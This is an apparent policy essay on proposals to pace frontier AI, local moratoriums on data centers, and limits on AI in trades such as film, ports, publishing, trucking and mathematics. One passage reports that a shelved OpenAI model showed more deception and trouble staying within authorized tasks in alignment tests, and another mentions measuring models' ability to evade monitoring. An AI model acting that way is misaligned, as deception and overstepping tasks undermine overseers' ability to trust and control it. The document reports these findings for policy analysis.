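Under his proposal, each lab would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a stated milestone. Limits based on loss would account for improvements in method. The Sanders and Casar bill instead sets its threshold by counting arithmetic operations, so a lab with a more efficient method could build a stronger model and stay under it.

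Pachocki also published OpenAI's own pretraining losses, although he knew that competitors would learn from them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as putting the urgency of shared safety measures above that concern. A METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February. If these losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity had been falling by about 2 percent a year and is now falling by about 14 percent. The data fit Amodei's account of a sudden acceleration, but they cannot show how much of it came from AI doing the research.

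### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three problems with using it as a limit.

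Loss takes no account of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems by getting rewards for success. Two models can therefore have the same loss and very different abilities. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists some of Kaplan's examples, with scores on an index of general capability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
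|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four and would have hit a limit first, but o1 and o3 were more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan's other two objections are about how labs would respond to a limit. They could shift their measured loss by changing the training setup or the format of the test, and they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be the more dangerous way to gain capability. For now, labs can compare only how fast their losses fall, because each measures loss on its own code. A common test text would let them compare the losses directly, but it would have to stay secret so that labs couldn't train on it.

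Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some independent evidence of how much progress a limit would miss. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the closed labs are similar, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would be a large effect, but the true effect would probably be smaller, because a lab that could no longer improve its pretraining would work harder on everything else.

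Kaplan's evidence rules out using loss as the only limit. It is a weaker objection to Pachocki's actual proposal, which already included other measurements. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The two scientists' positions are fairly close, and neither has yet named a number at which a lab would have to stop.

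### What the labs have held back so far

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the July incident, according to Axios. In September it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Shelving a model that was nearly ready to sell was a real commercial sacrifice, but a brief one, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

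Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November until January at the earliest. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers learned in training, from theft. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company also set itself a waiting period of only 14 days, during which it will not use a model that advances the frontier for research into making later models more capable.

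According to Parekh, Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better software for detecting misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers. Amodei describes these steps as experiments and has not made them permanent.

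### Whether a lab can set its own pace

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to Amodei being the one to propose a slowdown. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when he proposed it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asks whether the industry should "be permitted to police and regulate itself". Others go further and suspect regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are meant to restrain.

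This criticism applied to the most important part of the September plan. An evaluator who works inside Anthropic by invitation might soften a report because the company could withdraw access after an unwelcome one. Bank supervisors are in a stronger position because they work for the state and a bank cannot send them away. Amodei's comparison with banking therefore holds only once the law requires companies to give evaluators access.

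He replies that it should. In September he had already called on governments to impose the same duty on other frontier companies, and in November he also called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block training. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects officials to have to make contested judgments about which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. But Lifland would rather give them that power than trust companies to weigh their own risks and benefits.

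Karpf's point about motive is harder to settle. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent on the morning the November essay appeared, according to Reuters' account in Parekh's newsletter, so investors did not seem to think the plan would ruin the company. Either a sincere or a cynical company might have published it, and an outside inspector with legal powers would be useful in both cases.

Three proposals in Congress would create such powers, though none is law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion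 draft, comes closest to Amodei's outline. It would place government evaluators inside the labs and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028, after the 6 to 12 months that Amodei's September warning covered.

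### Whether it is too slow a slowdown

People who want to stop frontier AI development altogether think Amodei understands the danger but proposes far too little. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared the September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop the car. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have described the driver as slowing only to 85.

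Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policies for it. He estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improvement to a model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and that Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

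Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is a little too low. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since Amodei is considering the cost to a business rather than when dangerous capabilities arrive.

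These forecasts are not fully independent. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI progress would accelerate, so an error in it would affect both sets of results. Lifland also stresses that his figures are very uncertain. Still, four months is at most a third of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

The wait is only one of his five principles, though, and an agency could make it much longer. Blocking a model that failed a safety threshold might delay it far longer than any fixed waiting period would. Lifland doubts that thresholds are the best tool and would rather cap the computing power that labs use for AI research. With a cap, officials could at least slow development without first having to decide whether a model is safe.

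Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks a year or two would make a great difference. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. That is longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China raced ahead regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing, and he and Amodei would then face the same question of how slow that is. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) also accepts that it may be good to start with American regulation before any treaty exists.

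## The case for stopping data centers

Most people who fight data centers live near a planned site and object to what it would do to their bills, water and land, rather than trying to set the pace of AI research. NY Renews (2026), a coalition that supported a moratorium on data center permits in New York, argued that data centers use huge amounts of fresh water, pollute the air, threaten jobs and raise electricity bills, while bringing limited benefits to working people.

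Data centers can be enormous. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the developer Natelli Investments proposed a 190-acre campus in Wake County, North Carolina, with six buildings about 70 feet tall. The campus would have drawn 250 megawatts, about what 200,000 American homes use on average. Natelli withdrew its applications after months of protest and blamed changes to the local zoning rules.

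### Electricity bills

"Who does that cost go to? It doesn't go to the developer," a Wake County resident, Lorraine McAvoy, said of improvements to the grid.

An American electric utility is usually a regulated monopoly. When a data center asks to connect, the utility may have to build substations, long-distance power lines or a power plant. The developer usually pays for the line to its own site. The utility recovers the cost of upgrades to the shared grid, plus a profit, from all its customers over decades, and a state commission decides how to divide the charge. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on lines it needs only because of a new data center, and the commission divides the cost by electricity use. If the data center uses a third of the electricity, the other customers pay $200 million. If the data center closes after five years, they also pay most of its share.

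Data centers can also raise the price of the electricity itself. In wholesale markets, the most expensive power plant running at a given hour sets the price for all the others, so a large new customer can raise everyone's price if a more expensive plant has to run to meet the demand. But new demand can also lower bills. The cost of wires and power plants changes little with the amount of electricity sold, so a utility with spare capacity can spread that cost over more sales.

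There is evidence for both effects. The independent monitor of PJM, a grid that serves all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, calculated in 2025 that data centers had added $9.3 billion to the cost of reserving enough power plants for one year. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, states where electricity use grew fastest tended to have smaller price increases. Much of the difference is probably because many grids had spare capacity in those years, while PJM has since begun to run short.

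Virginia has more data centers than any other state. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found that data centers were paying their share of costs at the time. But it estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040. Rogelberg cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent by the end of the decade. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage, because wholesale power is only part of the bill.

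The complaint about bills is therefore stronger as a forecast than as an account of what most households have paid so far. Charging large customers for the upgrades they cause would also address it without stopping construction. In June 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to make sure residents do not pay for these upgrades, according to Texas Scorecard's *Abbott Directs Regulators To Make Data Centers Pay Their Own Infrastructure Costs*.

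### Water

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. In evaporative cooling, warm water from the building runs through a tower while fans blow air across it. Some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away, and the operator has to keep replacing it. (Much of the water that households use indoors goes down the drain and back to a river.) Evaporating one liter removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a 100-megawatt data center that relied on this method alone would evaporate

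100,000 kW × 24 h ÷ 0.67 kWh per liter ≈ 3.6 million liters

a day. That is nearly a million gallons, or about what 3,000 American households use.

Few data centers evaporate that much all year, because outside air can provide some of the cooling when the weather is cool. Others use closed-loop systems with air-cooled chillers, which recirculate the same water but usually need more electricity. A town that requires data centers to save water may therefore add to the strain on its grid.

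Google reported that its data centers worldwide used about 7.7 billion gallons of water in 2024, according to *Local Opposition Blocks $68 Billion in US AI Data Centers* (Mills, 2026). That is roughly what 70,000 American households use in a year, which is not much for a company of Google's size. But a significant share came from watersheds where water was already scarce, and a few sites that use a lot of water could matter a great deal to a dry county. The Virginia commission found that most data centers there used no more water than a large office building, but a few used far more.

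People worry most about data centers' water use where they already compete for water. Clayton Tucker, who was elected Texas agriculture commissioner in November 2026 after promising to fight data centers, said that ranchers everywhere he went feared for their dwindling water supplies. Independence County, Arkansas, cited its limited water supply when it adopted a moratorium on data centers through 2031, although nobody had proposed building one there.

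### Land, noise, taxes and jobs

Data centers need large, flat sites near power lines, and farmland often suits them. Mills reports that land in some Texas markets has risen from $40,000 to $300,000 an acre, and that a lobbyist for Virginia's home builders complained that data centers were outbidding builders. Such prices help farmers who want to sell but hurt those who rent or hope to expand. Neighbors who keep their land may have to live with the hum of cooling fans and with diesel generators that run during tests and power cuts. The noise varies by site, and setbacks and sound barriers can reduce it.

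Many states also exempt data centers from sales tax on equipment. These exemptions are expensive because the computers can cost more than the building, and owners replace them every few years. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, projects that the Texas exemption will cost nearly $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock. Matthew Rodriguez, a community organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that data centers "felt like kicking rural Texas while they were down." He said rural Texans heard there was no money for their schools while the state gave billions to data centers.

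Data centers create few permanent jobs for such large investments. The Virginia commission found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 50 people full time, and that construction can employ around 1,500 at its peak.

### A say in the decision

Some developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents may learn of a project only when the terms are nearly final. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, complained during the campaign that data centers were "guzzling up all our water" and that "the people have no say". According to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026), she wants to ban the nondisclosure agreements and include Texans when officials decide whether and how a data center comes to their community.

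This complaint would apply even if a data center used no water and paid for its own power. But a community that has a say may also approve a data center, as one town in Maine did.

### Counting the stopped projects

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. According to its *Data center opposition has consolidated*, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026.

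Growth then slowed. Between April and June, opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The number of groups reached only 843, according to 凤凰网's *AI数据中心反对声浪高涨，美国680亿美元项目遭搁置* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story.

These totals combine cancellations with delays, so a $2 billion project that starts six months late counts as much as one that the developer abandons. Data Center Watch sells its project-level data rather than publishing them, so outsiders can't easily separate cancellations from delays or check that protest was the main cause. Other causes are common. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of the year's 140 planned openings to be delayed or canceled, according to Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*. The firm blamed power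 constraints and shortages of grid equipment as well as local opposition.

Relae, a climate company, counts only projects that community opposition has stopped. It found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted that quarter at about $64 billion. If Relae and Data Center Watch judge projects in similar ways, most of the projects in Data Center Watch's totals have been delayed rather than canceled.

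### Zoning, charters and local bans

Towns and counties have the most direct legal power to stop data centers, because they decide what owners may build on their land. A developer who wants to build one on farmland usually needs the local government to rezone it, and officials can refuse or attach conditions. They can also adopt a moratorium on applications while they write rules on noise, water use and distance from homes.

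*The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reproduces data showing that local governments passed 173 such moratoriums in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025. Some acted before any developer had approached them. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium because developers had contacted neighboring communities (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). Acting early helps a town legally as well as politically, since a developer who already has a permit may have a right to build.

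A council can repeal its own moratorium, so some opponents have put bans into town charters, which generally take another public vote to change. Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages in November 2026. All ten passed, several with more than 70 percent of the vote, including those in Sunbury and Granville.

### Maine, New York and Texas

A statewide moratorium can block projects that a town would accept. In April 2026, Maine's legislature voted to halt permits for data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. In her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed this one if it had exempted a project with strong local support at a former paper mill in Jay.

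Data Center Watch writes that Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. But Governor Mills had vetoed the bill, and Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that its supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override her. The legislature let the veto stand, and Mills set up an advisory council instead. Maine did end its tax incentives for data centers, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

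New York became the first state with a data center moratorium on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. According to Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026), a law firm's summary, the order pauses discretionary state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. It exempts those that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research, and any project whose application was complete by the day she signed. Projects that need only local permits can also go ahead. Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but it has no fixed deadline and ends when the state finishes a study of the industry's effects.

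New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would apply to data centers of 20 megawatts or more and create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that the bill was on its way to Hochul in early December.

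In August, Texas Governor Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the state's main grid, and none could move forward until it was complete. The queue held requests for more than 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). That is more than five times the grid's record demand, so developers cannot have expected to build it all. Companies often apply in several places and keep the best site, and an audit can remove some of these duplicates without stopping any real projects.

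On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers, but it only partly complied. Baddour (2026) reports in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* that the campaign groups FracTracker and Public Citizen identified 35 permitting actions in the following weeks. These included at least six new stormwater permits, which developers need before they can clear and grade land. According to Foxhall (2026), in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*, the agency replied that it was obeying the order, and then suspended the six stormwater permits.

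| Measure | What it would stop | Until when | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine bill | Permits above 20 megawatts | November 2027 | Dead after the governor's veto |
| New York executive order | Some state permits from 50 megawatts | End of a state study, in about a year | In force |
| New York bill | State permits from 20 megawatts | One year | Awaiting the governor's decision |
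| Abbott's orders in Texas | Grid connections and environmental permits | End of the audits | In force, though critics dispute how fully |
| Hinojosa's promise in Texas | All new permits | New laws to protect residents | Hinojosa takes office in January |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | New AI data centers nationwide | National safeguards on safety, jobs, prices and the environment | Not law |

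The state measures give officials time to study grids and water, but the federal bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez also sets conditions about AI safety and workers' share of the gains. Their moratorium would apply nationwide, so a company couldn't escape one state's rules by moving to another. But it would also stop a data center that its neighbors want, as in Jay, and it would need the signature of President Trump, who is perhaps the industry's biggest supporter.

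### The November 2026 elections

The data center industry lost 40 of 41 local votes in the midterm elections, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Not all 40 losses were construction bans. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. Stanciuc's figures cover ten states, but Ruddock counts 13.

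Such lopsided results are strong evidence of opinion in these towns but weaker evidence of national opinion, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. Statewide races also suggest opposition to data centers, however. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor tracked by Data Center Watch, 12 supported bans or moratoriums and 32 wanted stronger regulation or restrictions. In Georgia, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates utilities for the first time since 1996, after campaigns about electricity bills.

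The Associated Press story that reported the count of governors, carried by ABC News as *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), cautioned that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters. In an NBC News exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. These findings are compatible, because a voter can name several major factors and still care most about the cost of living. Candidates often presented data centers as part of that problem. Data Center Watch itself wrote in September that there was limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections.

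Opposition to data centers changed what candidates promised. David Crowley, a Democrat, first opposed a moratorium in Wisconsin, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent, and won. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers.

### What the industry offers

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, told the Associated Press that moratoriums could deprive host communities of tax revenue and payments from technology companies, and that data centers also encourage investment in American manufacturing. The large technology companies also say they need data centers to stay ahead of China.

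Data centers often do bring tax revenue to the host community, even where the state gives up a lot of it. Sales tax exemptions mostly reduce state revenue, while property taxes go to counties and school districts. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, gets a large part of its revenue from them. A town that grants a long property tax exemption may gain much less, so residents have good reason to ask to see the contract before the vote.

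Data centers also create construction jobs, but these end when the building is finished. Northern Virginia has employed the same crews for many years because it keeps building, but a rural county with one site cannot offer that. In response, Hinojosa proposes requiring companies to hire licensed, union labor.

Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centers and asked lawmakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds". Such commitments could address many of the complaints if communities can enforce them. New York's order takes this approach by requiring a state agency to advise local governments on negotiating agreements with developers, which could pay for infrastructure or child care. A company's own framework is weaker because the company can change it after the data center is built.

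### Whether moratoriums slow AI

By the end of October, more than 300 local moratoriums had not visibly slowed data center construction nationally. Davis and Olson cite an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the American industry may add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. Nearly half of that capacity was already at an advanced stage of construction. New York's order had delayed nearly one gigawatt, or about 2 percent of the estimated 2027 total. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* likewise acknowledges the delays and moratoriums but reports that construction starts are still rising fast.

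Most moratoriums apply to new applications, so they don't affect capacity until years later. Companies can also move their projects elsewhere. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, but the city has no power over a site across the state line. Moving a project spares its would-be neighbors the noise and water use, but it may do little for their electricity bills, since the old and new sites could share a grid.

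Moving data centers to other states gets harder as more large states act together. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity, according to Stanciuc. That figure is an upper limit on what those states could stop, because it includes projects that already have permits and states that may choose mild rules. Texas matters most, with about a quarter of planned AI infrastructure construction. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) reports that analysts expect the election to slow construction.

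Even a real shortage of data centers would not mainly affect frontier AI. The labs could outbid smaller customers for the remaining space, or move computers from serving the public to training new models. Building permits cannot limit how labs use their computers, so opponents who want to slow the most capable models would need a rule that does, such as the cap on computing for AI research that Lifland prefers.

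The larger test will come in Texas, where two of the sites under construction, Stargate Frontier and Nexus Hubbard, are planned for a combined 8.2 gigawatts. Nexus Hubbard would mostly serve Anthropic. Hinojosa has promised to keep her moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. The legislature's next regular session ends in mid-2027, and the one after that is in 2029. If lawmakers fail to agree and she does not call them back early, a pause that voters expected to last a few months could last two years.

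## The case for limiting AI in particular trades and professions

Workers who want a say over AI in their own trade make three separate claims, and do not usually ask the labs to stop developing it. Novelists, illustrators and actors say that a company should ask and pay before it trains a model on their work or copies their voice. Dockworkers and drivers mostly want to protect jobs, and would object just as much to a machine that used nobody's work. Some professionals also say that AI can defeat the purpose of the work, even if it produces good results and nobody is laid off. Payment for training would not protect jobs, since a novelist who is paid fairly for the use of her books still loses her income if the model replaces her.

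### Hollywood's writers and actors

The Writers Guild of America struck from May to September 2023, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA from July to November. Both unions wanted better pay from streaming as well as limits on AI.

Screenwriters earn less for rewriting a script than for writing an original one. They feared that studios would generate a poor first draft with AI and hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate. Under the 2023 contract, AI output does not count as literary or source material, so it cannot reduce a writer's pay or credit. A studio must also tell writers when it gives them AI-generated text, and it cannot make them use AI. Actors won the right to consent to digital replicas of themselves and to be paid for them. But studios only have to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain when they use synthetic performers, which AI generates without copying any one actor.

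The writers did less well on AI training. Their guild only reserved the right to argue that studios and AI companies may not train models on members' scripts.

The next round of talks ended without a strike. The writers ratified a new contract on 24 April 2026, and the actors ratified theirs on 4 June (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026). Union leaders said the actors' deal protects against synthetic performers. About 19 percent of eligible members voted, and 91.42 percent of those who voted approved it (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). Members ratified television animation contracts in October (Ray, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, 2026).

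The main contracts run for four years instead of the usual three. The studios proposed the extra year, and SAG-AFTRA says it agreed only after they offered members enough in return. A longer contract keeps the AI clauses in force for longer, but it also delays the union's next chance to bargain over tools that do not exist yet.

These contracts bind only the companies that sign them. In September 2025 a London company promoted Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", and SAG-AFTRA condemned the character. Only producers who had signed a contract would have to negotiate with the union before using the character.

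### The dockworkers

The dockworkers' dispute was about automated cranes and gates rather than frontier AI. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, broke off contract talks in June 2024 over a system in Mobile, Alabama, that checked trucks in and out without using union members. Its president, Harold Daggett, wanted a complete ban on automation.

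About 45,000 members of the dockworkers' union struck on 1 October 2024. Three days later the employers offered a 62 percent raise over six years, and they went back to work while talks about automation continued. The final contract, which members ratified in February 2025, bars fully automated terminals. Employers may introduce semi-automated cranes if they also add jobs for dockworkers.

That was less than Daggett had demanded, but much more than most workers could get from a three-day strike. The East and Gulf Coast ports handle around half of America's container trade, and ships cannot easily unload anywhere else. In 2008, a different union on the West Coast gave employers the right to automate, and several terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated.

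### Authors and artists in court

Most novelists and illustrators cannot strike, because they have no common employer. American antitrust law also generally treats freelancers as businesses, so freelancers who agree on a minimum price might be breaking the law. Many novelists and illustrators have sued AI companies for copyright infringement instead.

The American cases depend mostly on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Whether copying qualifies depends partly on what the copier does with the work and whether the copying harms the work's market. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train on books and to scan print copies it had bought, but not to keep a library of more than seven million pirated copies.

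American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement. About 480,000 books qualified for the case, so in theory Anthropic could have owed

480,000 × $150,000 = $72 billion.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before legal fees, which many authors share with their publishers. Judge Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025. Anthropic paid because it had pirated the books. By his reasoning, a lab that buys one copy of each book can train on all of them without owing the authors anything more.

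Other judges have reasoned differently. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected a similar claim against Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm. But he thought training without permission would often be illegal, since a model could flood the market with competing books. In February 2025 another judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used another company's legal summaries to build a competing search tool. The visual artists' main case, against Stability AI and other image companies, has moved slowly since January 2023.

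The outcome of a copyright claim also depends on location. Getty Images dropped its claim about training from its British case against Stability AI because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain, and it lost most of its remaining claims in November 2025. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorized German song lyrics.

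### Human drivers

The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck and delivery drivers, have asked legislatures to require a trained person in heavy autonomous vehicles. California's legislature passed such a bill in 2023 by wide margins, for vehicles over about 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying existing law was sufficient, and vetoed a similar bill in 2024. State rules at the time barred companies from testing driverless trucks of that weight, which gave the union much of what it wanted. In April 2025 the state proposed lifting that restriction.

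The union argues mainly from safety, but its members' jobs are also at stake. Drivers' pay and benefits make up about two fifths of the cost of running a truck in the United States. A self-driving truck that must still carry a driver would save its owner little, so the rule would remove most of the reason to buy one.

The safety argument is weaker for cars. In Waymo's analyses, its driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But city taxis are poor evidence about an 80,000-pound truck at highway speed, so a temporary requirement for a driver would be reasonable while companies gather better evidence. Meanwhile, companies can operate in states with looser rules. Aurora started hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, though it soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request.

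### The mathematicians

Mathematicians had little reason to worry about AI until it began to solve their most famous problems. OpenAI started training a new model on 28 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems.

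On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration against the labs' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark. Tao (2026) reproduces the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medalists argue that until recently, nobody could solve a famous problem without new ideas, so a solution was a reliable sign of better understanding. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the proof, until a student could learn it from a textbook. They say AI can now supply the proof before anyone has understood it. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for insight. They also worry about students, who develop their skills on problems their supervisors pick.

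This complaint would remain even if every mathematician kept a salary, but pay and status also matter. András Juhász, an Oxford professor, writes in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians, including himself, fear for their jobs, and that recent statements often mix up this fear with the aims of research. He would protect people's ability to understand mathematics, but would not keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working.

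The medalists did not ask for any specific rule, but the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) had proposed several in June. More than 4,400 people have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take full responsibility for correctness, and give credit only to humans. It also asks publishers to let authors keep their papers out of training data. Labs value these papers partly because a computer can check formal proofs automatically, so a model can practice on endless problems and have its answers graded reliably.

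OpenAI responded to the medalists by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. The mathematicians instead formed an independent board, AGMAI, which has nine members and no power over any company. Hairer (2026), who had also signed the declaration, says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the labs do not pay the board's members.

The group received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians, then published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September. OpenAI released a large batch of results a week later, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* shows how far it followed the advice:

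| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Declined; it called such tests important |
| Publish the prompts, reasoning and cost for each result | Ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of computing; it did not mention prompts |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Statistics on the problems it attempted |
| Use a repository that no lab controls | Its own page on GitHub, while it explores alternatives |
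| Pay for work on human understanding | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

OpenAI accepted several requests about how to publish results, but not the one that would have slowed it down. It also left some of the editing to mathematicians. Torres (2026) notes in *No. 031* that by late October volunteers were adding citations to OpenAI's papers and clarifying the proofs.

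Mathematicians had more success opposing an event in their own field. In August students at the California Institute of Technology announced a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to work on unsolved problems, with $1 million in computing credits from Anthropic and a matching sum from OpenAI. About 2,000 people signed a letter against it, and a similar number applied to take part or judge. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI dropped its sponsorship, Anthropic and the organizers ended their collaboration, and students on both sides redesigned the event around finding new proofs of old results.

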